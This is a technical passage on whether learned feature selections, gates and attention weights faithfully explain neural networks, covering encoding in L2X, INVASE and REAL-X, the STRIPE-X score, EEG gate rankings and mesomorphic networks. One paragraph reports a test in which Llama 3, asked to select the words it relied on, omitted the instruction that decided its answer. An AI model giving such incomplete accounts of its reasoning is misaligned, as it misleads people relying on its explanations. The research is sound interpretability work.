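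The selector can also pass on probabilities through its choice of mask. A table with 20 columns has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 masks with at most two features, enough to encode probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of half a percentage point. In a lending model, the selector could pass on an applicant's risk by selecting two columns that have nothing to do with it.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues compared the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X, an evaluator not trained on the selector's masks.

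| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network given all the pixels reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X came within two points of that with a single pixel, but on the same selections the evaluator was no more accurate than if it had always predicted "1". REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method.

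L2X looks especially bad here because of how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full network's. L2X met that condition with one pixel because of the code. A larger limit might have produced less misleading selections, but this is a natural way to choose the limit, and someone who used it without an independent evaluator would see only the 96%.

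The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, and Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimization with so many features. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) calls the same failure "Encoding Prediction in the Explanation" and says it is common in methods that train the two networks together.

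### Deciding features left out

In the hospital example, the selector can read the troponin result and, if it is abnormal, reveal the heart scan. If it is normal, the selector can reveal the X-ray instead. The predictor receives only the revealed result and predicts that the outcome will match it. This is right 90% of the time, which is the best any model can do. Revealing the troponin result too would add a penalty without improving the predictions, so the best mask leaves it out for every patient. A doctor who read the masks would not learn that troponin matters, or why the X-ray counted for one patient and not for another.

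Jethani and colleagues prove this for data that follow a decision tree in which each final branch uses a different set of features. The best solution omits control flow features, their term for features that only decide which branch applies.

They then tested the methods on three artificial data sets, each with 10,000 training rows and 11 features. In the first, the eleventh feature determined whether the answer depended on the first two features or on the next four.

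| Method | Deciding feature selected | Relevant features selected | Irrelevant share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% |

In theory, L2X and INVASE should never select the deciding feature. Jethani and colleagues think INVASE sometimes selected it because its training was incomplete, and L2X did because its limit of four features let it select more than it needed. The fixed limit also explains some of L2X's irrelevant selections, since about half the rows have only three relevant features.

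### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code. For each training row, the program flips a coin for every feature to decide whether to reveal it, and the predictor learns to give the right answer from the revealed features. The selector trains on the same objective as before, but its masks never affect the predictor's training. The selector then can't signal a 7 by revealing the pixel set aside for it, because that pixel was revealed equally often for every digit during the predictor's training. EVAL-X trains in the same way, but scores other methods' selections rather than helping make them.

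The hospital example shows how this can bring the deciding feature back. In training, the troponin was abnormal in half of the cases with an abnormal heart scan, so a predictor that receives only an abnormal scan should put the chance of complications at 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If it also receives an abnormal troponin result, the chance rises to 90%. Revealing the troponin along with the relevant image raises the average log probability of the correct outcome from −0.441 to −0.325, which improves the selector's objective as long as the penalty λ is below 0.116. In the artificial test where REAL-X always found the deciding feature, λ was 0.05.

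However, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections are irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. To check that random masks were responsible for the improvement, they built a version of REAL-X that trains its two networks together. It selected the deciding feature only 35.0% of the time.

EVAL-X is a good check on L2X and INVASE, but a less neutral one on REAL-X, whose predictor is trained in the same way. It is also less reliable for very small selections from large inputs. If each of 784 pixels has an even chance of being revealed, training images have about 392 revealed pixels and almost never just one. The 11.4% for L2X is therefore an extrapolation, although one pixel clearly can't identify a digit. For the artificial data, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 possible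 subsets of the 11 features, and EVAL-X gave similar results. There are far too many subsets of 784 pixels to do the same for the images.

In a test on chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg warned that plausible explanations are not necessarily faithful.

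Freezing the predictor also prevents it from learning a code. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains a masking network by passing each masked input through a frozen predictor. But *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* warns that masked inputs cause artefacts in a network trained on complete inputs.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition that covers both failures. A selection encodes if

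P(y | revealed values, this mask was chosen) ≠ P(y | revealed values)

for some masks that actually occur. In other words, knowing that the selector chose these features says something about the answer that their values don't. If the selector reveals only the relevant image, the two sides are 90% and 70%, so the selection encodes. A method that reveals the same features for every row never encodes, because its choice carries no information.

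By this definition, REAL-X can encode too. If the selector may reveal only one feature, it can't reveal both the troponin and the relevant image, and the relevant image alone scores best. Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X with this limit on artificial data, and its selections left out the deciding feature in at least 80% of rows. In an image test, each input contained two pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and a colour patch determined which picture gave the label. REAL-X selected the right picture every time and never selected the colour patch.

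They therefore propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · (information about y in the choice of mask, given the revealed values)

They set α to 20. For the hospital example, the scores can be worked out exactly.

| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relevant image only | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
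| Always the heart scan | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always troponin | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X always gives its best score to a selection that doesn't encode. But it also ranks the encoding selection above the two fixed ones. They prove that STRIPE-X, with a large enough α, scores any given encoding selection below any given non-encoding one. They also show that ROAR can give its best possible score to an encoding selection, because once the relevant image is removed, the remaining features contain no information about the outcome.

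A higher STRIPE-X score doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. Troponin alone has no predictive value in this example, yet an explanation that always reveals it scores higher than one that reveals the relevant image. The score is better suited to detecting encoding than to choosing among explanations that encode slightly. The information term must also be estimated with additional models, and α multiplies their errors.

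Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and select every word it relied on. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In over 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

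### Readers who take a selection at face value

The harm from encoding depends on who reads the selection. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that show a person a few features of each case, such as the key points of a job application. Their naive reader uses only the values shown, as EVAL-X does. Their sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those features, as a predictor trained together with the selector does.

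Guo and Spiess prove that the best selections for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones and computationally intractable to find. They recommend designing for naive readers. That seems right for credit denials, since an applicant who receives a list of reasons cannot know how the lender's software picked them.

One simulation was based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, each with 44 characteristics. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price. The algorithm has access to the complete record, including the price, so it can probably leave out features that would push the reader's estimate away from the true price.

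Using the correct answer to choose features helps the reader reach that answer, but it gives a one-sided picture of the evidence. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that features chosen this way can predict the correct answer better than all the features together. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. Leaving out "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain makes the chance appear to be 80%. Choosing features with the model's predicted class instead stops the correct answer from leaking through the selection on average, but the selection can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

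### What a zero in a mask means

The selector receives a feature before the mask hides it from the predictor, so the model may still use a feature whose mask value is zero. A fixed gate of zero rules this out. Measuring what the model uses requires treating the selector and predictor as a single model and scrambling the feature before it reaches either of them.

For the hospital model that reveals only the relevant image, the ordinary error rate is 10%. Scrambling the troponin column changes the troponin result for half the patients. For those patients, the selector reveals the wrong image, and the prediction is right only half the time. The error rate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%, so the reliance is 30% / 10% = 3.

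| Feature | Average mask value | Reliance of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin | 0 | 3 |
| Heart scan | 0.5 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.5 | 3 |

The model relies equally on all three features, but a ranking by average mask value puts troponin last, with a score of zero.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove that a selection leaks nothing about the answer or the hidden features if and only if the probability of choosing it depends solely on the values it reveals. L2X and INVASE break this rule, and REAL-X can too, because their selectors receive the whole row. Oosterhuis and colleagues say that REAL-X's random masks seem to help but don't address the underlying problem.

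Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in stages. At each stage, the selector sees only the values already revealed, and either stops or reveals more. It has seen no values before its first choice, so that choice has to follow the same rule for every row. For the hospital, SUWR could reveal the troponin result first and then the heart scan or the X-ray, depending on that result. It would reach the full 90% accuracy, and the mask would show both features that mattered. However, SUWR can't hide a feature once it has revealed it, so the feature stays in the explanation even if it turns out to be useless.

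*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) also selects one unobserved feature at a time. It trains the predictor separately at first, then jointly with the selector. In L2X, joint training allows a code to develop. This risk is much smaller if the selector receives only the revealed values, because it then has no hidden information to pass on.

When features are revealed in stages like this, a zero in a row's final mask means that neither the selector nor the predictor received that feature's value, so changing it cannot affect that row's prediction. If the selector chooses at random, changing the feature cannot affect the probability of arriving at that mask either. This is the same guarantee that a closed gate gives, but it applies to one row instead of the whole table.

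## Whether learning a score inside the network makes it faithful

A closed gate proves that the network ignores a feature, but most features end up with weights above zero. People read those weights as a ranking, and the argument for doing so is better than any argument for ranking features by a forest's scores. A gate lies on the path from the feature to the prediction, and training adjusts it, like every other weight, to reduce the loss. If a useful feature had a small gate, training could reduce the loss by enlarging it, so the largest gates should belong to the features the network depends on most. This ranking also doesn't require running the network on impossible rows. *ScAtt* (2024), which scores genes in a network trained on single-cell data from Alzheimer's disease, calls it "natural to assume" that larger weights mean more important features.

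The argument assumes that the weights take part in the computation and that ranking features by the size of their weights also ranks them by effect. It also assumes that the network trained with these weights is the one somebody wants to explain, and that the ranking stays the same when the network is trained again.

### The four premises

Gates take part in the network's computation. That makes them better than a forest's scores, which would stay the same if someone broke the network. But taking part isn't enough to make a gate's score faithful, since every first-layer weight takes part too, and nobody reads a single weight as a feature's importance.

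A component can also look selective and have almost no effect. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined the attention heads of TabPFN-2.5, which are parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights. On a table where the outcome was a·b + c, two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention equally sharply. Removing one changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, and removing the other changed almost nothing. The experiment tested heads rather than features and covered only two artificial tables.

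The premise about size is weaker because larger weights in the next layer can make up for a small gate. The size of a multiplier also depends on the feature's units, since a mass in grams needs a multiplier a thousand times smaller than the same mass in kilograms.

The gated network is the right one to examine if it is the model a company uses. But if a lender wants to explain an ungated network it already has, training a gated version produces a second network, which may use the features differently.

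The stability results for gates ranged from perfect agreement on an artificial table to very little agreement on gene data. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because scores can be the same in every run and still be wrong. Faithful scores should also differ between two training runs if the resulting networks rely on different features.

### Seven features of a simulated EEG

*Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) compared learned gates with retraining ablation. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers generated artificial recordings with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for groups of neurons that excite and inhibit one another. They varied four settings between simulations: the strength of the connections, the average input, the time scale of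 the neurons' responses and the strength of inhibition. The network had to estimate these settings from a recording.

The network received seven summary numbers from each of five electrodes:

- total signal power
- the dominant frequency
- the spectral slope, which describes how quickly power falls at higher frequencies
- skewness and kurtosis, which describe the spread of the signal's values
- Hjorth mobility, which describes how fast the signal changes
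- Hjorth complexity, which describes how far its shape is from a plain sine wave

The researchers standardized each number and multiplied it by its feature's gate, which was the same for all five electrodes. A small network computed the gates for each recording from all seven features, so they are masks rather than fixed weights. In the sigmoid version, each gate could take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In the softmax version, the seven gates added up to 1, so a larger gate for one feature left less for the others. A feature's learned score was the average of |z| · α, where z is its standardized value and α is its gate.

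For the comparison, the researchers removed one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch and recorded how far R² fell. R² measures how well the network recovers the four settings, and a value of 1 means perfect recovery. They repeated everything with nine random seeds.

| Feature | Fall in R² when removed | Sigmoid score (rank) | Softmax score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
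| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

The two kinds of ranking were negatively correlated for every seed, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 for the sigmoid gates and −0.56 for the softmax gates. Removing total power hurt performance five times as much as removing any other feature, yet it ranked last with one kind of gate and second last with the other. Without total power, the correlation was still −0.41 for both kinds of gate.

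Poor predictions do not explain the result, since the average R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates. Instability does not explain it either. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the gate rankings as consistent across seeds, and the correlation between the two kinds of gate was 0.64.

Some of the disagreement comes from the formula for the score. Standardizing gives every feature the same variance, but a feature's average |z| still depends on how its values are distributed. A feature that is always +1 or −1 has an average |z| of 1. A feature that is 3 in a tenth of the rows and −1/3 in the rest has the same mean and variance, but an average |z| of 0.6. With equal gates, the second feature would score 40% lower, regardless of how the network used it. When Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the features by the gates alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30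 and −0.21 but remained statistically significant.

The ranks also exaggerate some small differences. Removing kurtosis, skewness or Hjorth complexity had nearly the same effect, so their order means little. Five of the seven softmax scores lie between 0.123 and 0.132.

### What retraining says about the gated network

Deshmukh and colleagues treat retraining ablation as the gold standard, but it measures what the task needs, and a retrained network can make up for a missing feature with the others. The two features with the highest sigmoid scores, dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility, both describe how fast the signal oscillates, and for a pure sine wave they differ only by a constant factor. Like the two identical columns earlier, each can probably replace much of the other, so removing either one should hurt performance only slightly even if the gated network relies heavily on both.

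The two rankings may not describe the same kind of network. Deshmukh and colleagues report 90 training runs. Training three designs with nine seeds each takes 27 runs, and removing each of seven features with nine seeds takes the other 63, so the removals can cover only one of the three designs. They did not scramble features in the fixed gated networks, which would have tested the gates directly. The correlation of −0.61 therefore does not measure how badly the gates describe their own network.

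The result for total power is harder to explain away. Suppose someone scrambles total power in a trained gated network. The network then predicts from six real features and an unrelated number, so on average it cannot beat the best possible predictor that has only the six. For every model f,

e_switch(f) ≥ L₋ⱼ

where e_switch is the expected loss with feature j scrambled and L₋ⱼ is the lowest loss that any model can reach without feature j. The networks retrained without total power had an R² of roughly 0.58. If that is close to the best possible, scrambling total power would reduce the sigmoid network's R² from 0.79 to 0.58 or lower.

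Retraining therefore sets a lower limit, but no upper limit, on how much an accurate network relies on a feature. Scrambling the dominant frequency might reduce performance by 0.02 or 0.30. For the sigmoid gates to be right about total power, scrambling each of the other six features would have to reduce performance by more than 0.21, including the spectral slope, whose removal made no measurable difference. That is possible but unlikely, so the gates are very probably wrong about the most important feature. The order of the other six remains open. Scrambling would have settled it with little computation, because it requires no retraining.

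### Masks, attention and SHAP on census data

Deshmukh and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on the Adult data, a set of census records for predicting income. It covered TabNet's masks and the attention weights of two other networks for tables, TabTransformer and SAINT. The reference was KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the trained model many times. Over 750 randomly chosen people, the rank correlations between the learned scores and the absolute KernelSHAP values were

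- 0.07 for TabNet
- −0.01 or 0.00 for TabTransformer, depending on how the researchers summarized its attention
- −0.04 or 0.01 for SAINT, again depending on the summary

These are close to what random scores would give. TabNet's published global ranking agreed much better with SHAP's. The later comparison used scores for individual people, and two methods' scores can differ for individuals even if their averages over the table are similar.

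KernelSHAP's values depend on how it fills in missing features, so they are not ground truth either. TabNet did better in a retraining test on the same data. When the researchers removed the lowest-ranked features first, TabNet's ranking was the only one that preserved accuracy significantly better than the rest. Its masks were therefore somewhat useful for choosing columns, although they did not match KernelSHAP's explanations of individual predictions.

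### The attention debate

The question is older than these tabular networks. In a text model with attention, each word i has a vector vᵢ and a weight aᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the model passes on the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The attention weight aᵢ may not measure the importance of word i. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They also found very different weights that would have produced nearly the same prediction for the same text. This can easily happen when words have similar vectors. If v₁ = v₂, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between the two words does not change the prediction. The networks of the time mixed information between neighbouring words before applying attention, which made the vectors more alike.

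Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained models and checked whether the decision changed. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the weights sometimes tracked the effect on the decision, but too inconsistently to be a reliable measure of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model must produce all its weights with one set of parameters. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not disprove the first, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects an explanation to do.

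The reply is a good answer to the argument from alternative weights. If a network gave a word a weight of 0.9, that is the weight it used, even if other weights would have worked. But the reply doesn't show that inputs with larger weights have larger effects. If two inputs have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 10, their contributions are 0.8 and 2, so the input with the smaller weight contributes more. Later layers can change their relative effects again.

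### Attention over the columns of a table

The best evidence for attention scores comes from FT-Transformer, a network that turns each column into a vector and applies attention to these vectors and to an extra one that collects information for the prediction. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) takes the attention from this extra vector to each column and averages it over rows, heads and layers. On California house prices, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with a permutation ranking, averaged over five runs, compared with 0.84 for integrated gradients.

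The EEG comparison lacked this kind of test, in which scrambling a feature measures how much the trained network depends on it. The agreement is also much stronger than on the Adult data, where the correlations were near zero. Part of the difference may be that FT-Transformer's scores come only from the attention of the vector used for the prediction, while the scores for TabTransformer and SAINT came from attention among the features. Averaging over rows probably helped too. The test used the training rows, so it measured how much the network relied on each feature to fit cases it had already seen.

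TabPFN has given similar results. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested it on artificial tables with two informative columns. With six columns of noise, attention fell mostly on the label in an early layer, spread over the features in the middle layers, and concentrated on the two informative columns in the last layer. SHAP also ranked those two far above the other columns, in the same order as attention did. As Hu and Ghelichi widened the table to 512 columns, the two informative columns still ranked highest by attention.

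They then replaced some of the noise with columns computed from the informative pair by non-linear formulas. Predictions stayed just as accurate, but some of the attention moved to the new columns. With eight such columns, one of the original pair dropped out of SHAP's top two, and the attention ranking changed in a similar way. This counts in favour of the scores, because if the network uses the substitutes, faithful scores should reflect that, even if a researcher wants to find the original causes.

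The tables with pure noise are an easier test, since only two columns were informative and an accurate network had to rely on them. The choice of layer also matters, since an early layer would have given a different ranking. Some versions of TabPFN don't have one attention weight per column. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, left TabPFN's attention out of their analysis because the model encodes features in groups.

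Dubbeldam and colleagues tested whether attention shows which features interact. They generated tables of ten variables with known direct links, then trained FT-Transformer and three networks that learn a graph of connections. In all four networks, a linked pair got a higher weight than an unlinked pair about half the time, no better than chance, even with 100,000 training rows. A statistical method designed to find such links identified them almost perfectly on the simpler tables.

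Their test compares the weights with the data rather than with the network's behaviour, and a network might predict well through connections other than the true links. But restricting the networks to the true links improved their predictions in most cases when training data were scarce, so the learned connections were not ideal for prediction either. The result doesn't contradict the 0.81 for FT-Transformer, because attention could show roughly which columns matter to the output without showing which ones work together.

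Many papers include no such test. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025), for example, averages the attention in the last layer, finds high scores for the lesion's location and for whether it has grown or itched, and interprets them as a sign that the model focuses on clinically meaningful features. This match with clinical knowledge makes the scores plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

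### Neural additive models

Some networks avoid the problem because the score is a term in the prediction, with nothing after it that could change its effect. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each fⱼ can be any curve. If an applicant's debt changes from 2 to 3, the output changes by exactly f_debt(3) − f_debt(2), whatever the values of the other features, even in rows unlike the training data. In classification, a fixed function turns the sum into a probability, so this exact change applies to the sum, not the probability.

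Rescaling is no longer a problem because every term is in the units of the output. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another would still leave the output unchanged, but shifting every curve so that its average is zero removes this ambiguity. The shifted curve is the feature's marginal Shapley value. An additive model therefore works like a scorecard with curves in place of point tables, and a lender could calculate the shortfalls for a credit denial directly from it.

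The drawback of an additive model is that no feature can change another's effect. In the hospital example, the troponin result determines whether the heart scan or the X-ray matters. An additive model can make the best prediction for at most seven of the eight combinations of results, because a given change in troponin always moves its output in the same direction. Its accuracy is therefore at most 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80%, compared with 90% for a model with interactions.

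In the benchmark behind the Adult comparison, a neural additive model classified 83.4% of the census cases correctly, compared with 86.1% for SAINT. On a large particle-physics dataset, it reached only 53.9%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary network. Poor training must explain part of that gap, because a linear model reached 64.1% on the same data and an additive model can represent any linear model.

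The design guarantees that the curves accurately describe the trained model, but it can't determine which of two correlated features matters in the world. If two columns are identical, one training run may produce the curves x₁ and 0, and another x₁/2 and x₂/2.

### Mesomorphic networks

Interpretable mesomorphic networks keep the readable sum but allow interactions. A deep network reads the whole row and produces the weights of a linear formula for that row:

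f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)·x₁ + … + w_d(x)·x_d

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) explains why this model is less transparent than a linear regression, even though the products add up exactly to the prediction. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the correct weights of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do weights of 7 and 0. If the deep network adjusts the first weight for every row, it can predict perfectly while the second feature always appears to have no effect. The network still uses the second feature to set the first weight, much as a selector can use features that its mask hides.

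Hammer and colleagues partly blame the L1 penalty on the weights, which is supposed to make explanations simpler. In this example, the penalty is proportional to 4 for the correct weights and 7 for the false ones, so it does not favour the false ones. But weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14, with a penalty proportional to only 3.5. The solution with the smallest penalty always puts all the weight on the term with the largest multiplier. The intercept w₀ has a multiplier of 1, so when all the features in a row are smaller than 1 in size, that solution uses only the intercept.

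This is almost exactly what happened in one of their experiments. The outcome was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, and they examined a row with x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333.

| | Correct local value | Original network | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

Both networks predicted well, with test errors of 0.0115 and 0.0118, of which noise accounts for 0.01. Yet someone reading the original network's weights would conclude that neither feature had any effect.

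The new penalty, called local fidelity regularization, checks the weights on neighbouring points. For each training row x, the program picks another row x′ with the same class or a similar outcome and creates a point somewhere on the line between them:

x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1

It then compares the network's actual prediction at x̃ with the prediction from the linear formula for x. The penalty is the average over K such points of

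(f(x̃) − w₀(x) − w₁(x)·x̃₁ − … − w_d(x)·x̃_d)²

In the example with y = x₁ + 3x₂, the network predicts 15 at the neighbouring point (3, 4). The correct weights from (2, 4) also give 15, so the penalty is zero. The false weights of 7 and 0 give 21, for a penalty of 36.

Hammer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known answers. Their main measure was the squared difference between the explanation's slopes and the model's actual local response. On a step-shaped relationship, it was 0.13 with the new penalty, 3.95 for the original mesomorphic network, 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. LIME and SHAP explained a different network without the penalty, so some of the advantage may come from the penalized model being easier to describe. SHAP also isn't meant to estimate slopes.

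The rankings improved less consistently. On the step-shaped data, the correlation with Shapley values rose from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME's. On a smooth non-linear relationship, the correlation was −0.04 with the penalty and −0.03 without it. On several other ranking measures, the learned scores did no better than LIME or SHAP.

The sum is exact by design, but the faithfulness penalty only encourages the weights to match the network's behaviour near the training data, so someone still has to measure the remaining error. Hammer and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the penalty guarantees faithful explanations. It also can't separate identical columns. Every point between two real rows has x̃₁ = x̃₂, so only the total of the two weights affects the penalty. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 11 and −10 satisfy the faithfulness penalty equally well. The L1 penalty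 rules out the last pair but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

The extra flexibility may not always be worth it. On seven real data sets, the average AUROC was 0.818 with the new penalty and 0.808 without it. Ordinary logistic regression, whose weights are the same for every row, averaged 0.820.

### Checking a learned score

Anyone who wants to use gates, masks or attention as importance scores can check them against the trained network at little extra cost.

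1. **Standardize the inputs.** Subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, using only the training rows. This removes the effect of units, and a gate of zero then amounts to giving every case the average value. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, forecast deaths in armed conflicts, so they calculate the averages from past months only, which keeps information about the future out of the inputs.

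2. **Train several seeds.** Keep the data and settings the same, and record the scores and the accuracy of each network. Deshmukh and colleagues used nine seeds, at about three minutes per training run on a laptop's graphics processor.

3. **Set each gate to zero.** Do this in the trained network, one feature at a time, leave everything else unchanged and measure the loss on held-out rows. Iacus and colleagues use this test for their own gates. It closes only the path through the gate, so if another part of the network also reads the feature, the test misses that part's effect.

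4. **Scramble each feature in the fixed network.** Shuffle the column before it reaches either the gates or the predictor, and repeat the shuffle several times. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies such a test to held-out patients from three collections. It notes that shuffling also moves the markers for missing values, so a score can reflect whether a measurement was taken as well as its result. Columns that overlap heavily should also be scrambled together.

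5. **Compare the rankings within each seed, then between seeds.** Look at the sizes of the effects too, because near-ties can change places without any real disagreement.

The numbers in steps 3 and 4 can differ. For f = x₁ in the table with identical columns, setting the gate to zero raises the loss from 0.1 to 1.1, while scrambling the feature raises it to 2.1. The difference is more informative when closing a feature's gate barely raises the loss but scrambling the feature raises it a lot. The feature then probably acts through other features' gates, as troponin does in the hospital example.

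If the learned scores match the scrambling results for every seed, they are a reasonable shortcut for networks of that design on that data. Otherwise, the scrambling results are the better ranking. If the scrambling results differ between seeds, the networks rely on different features, and the ranking for the network in use is the one to report.
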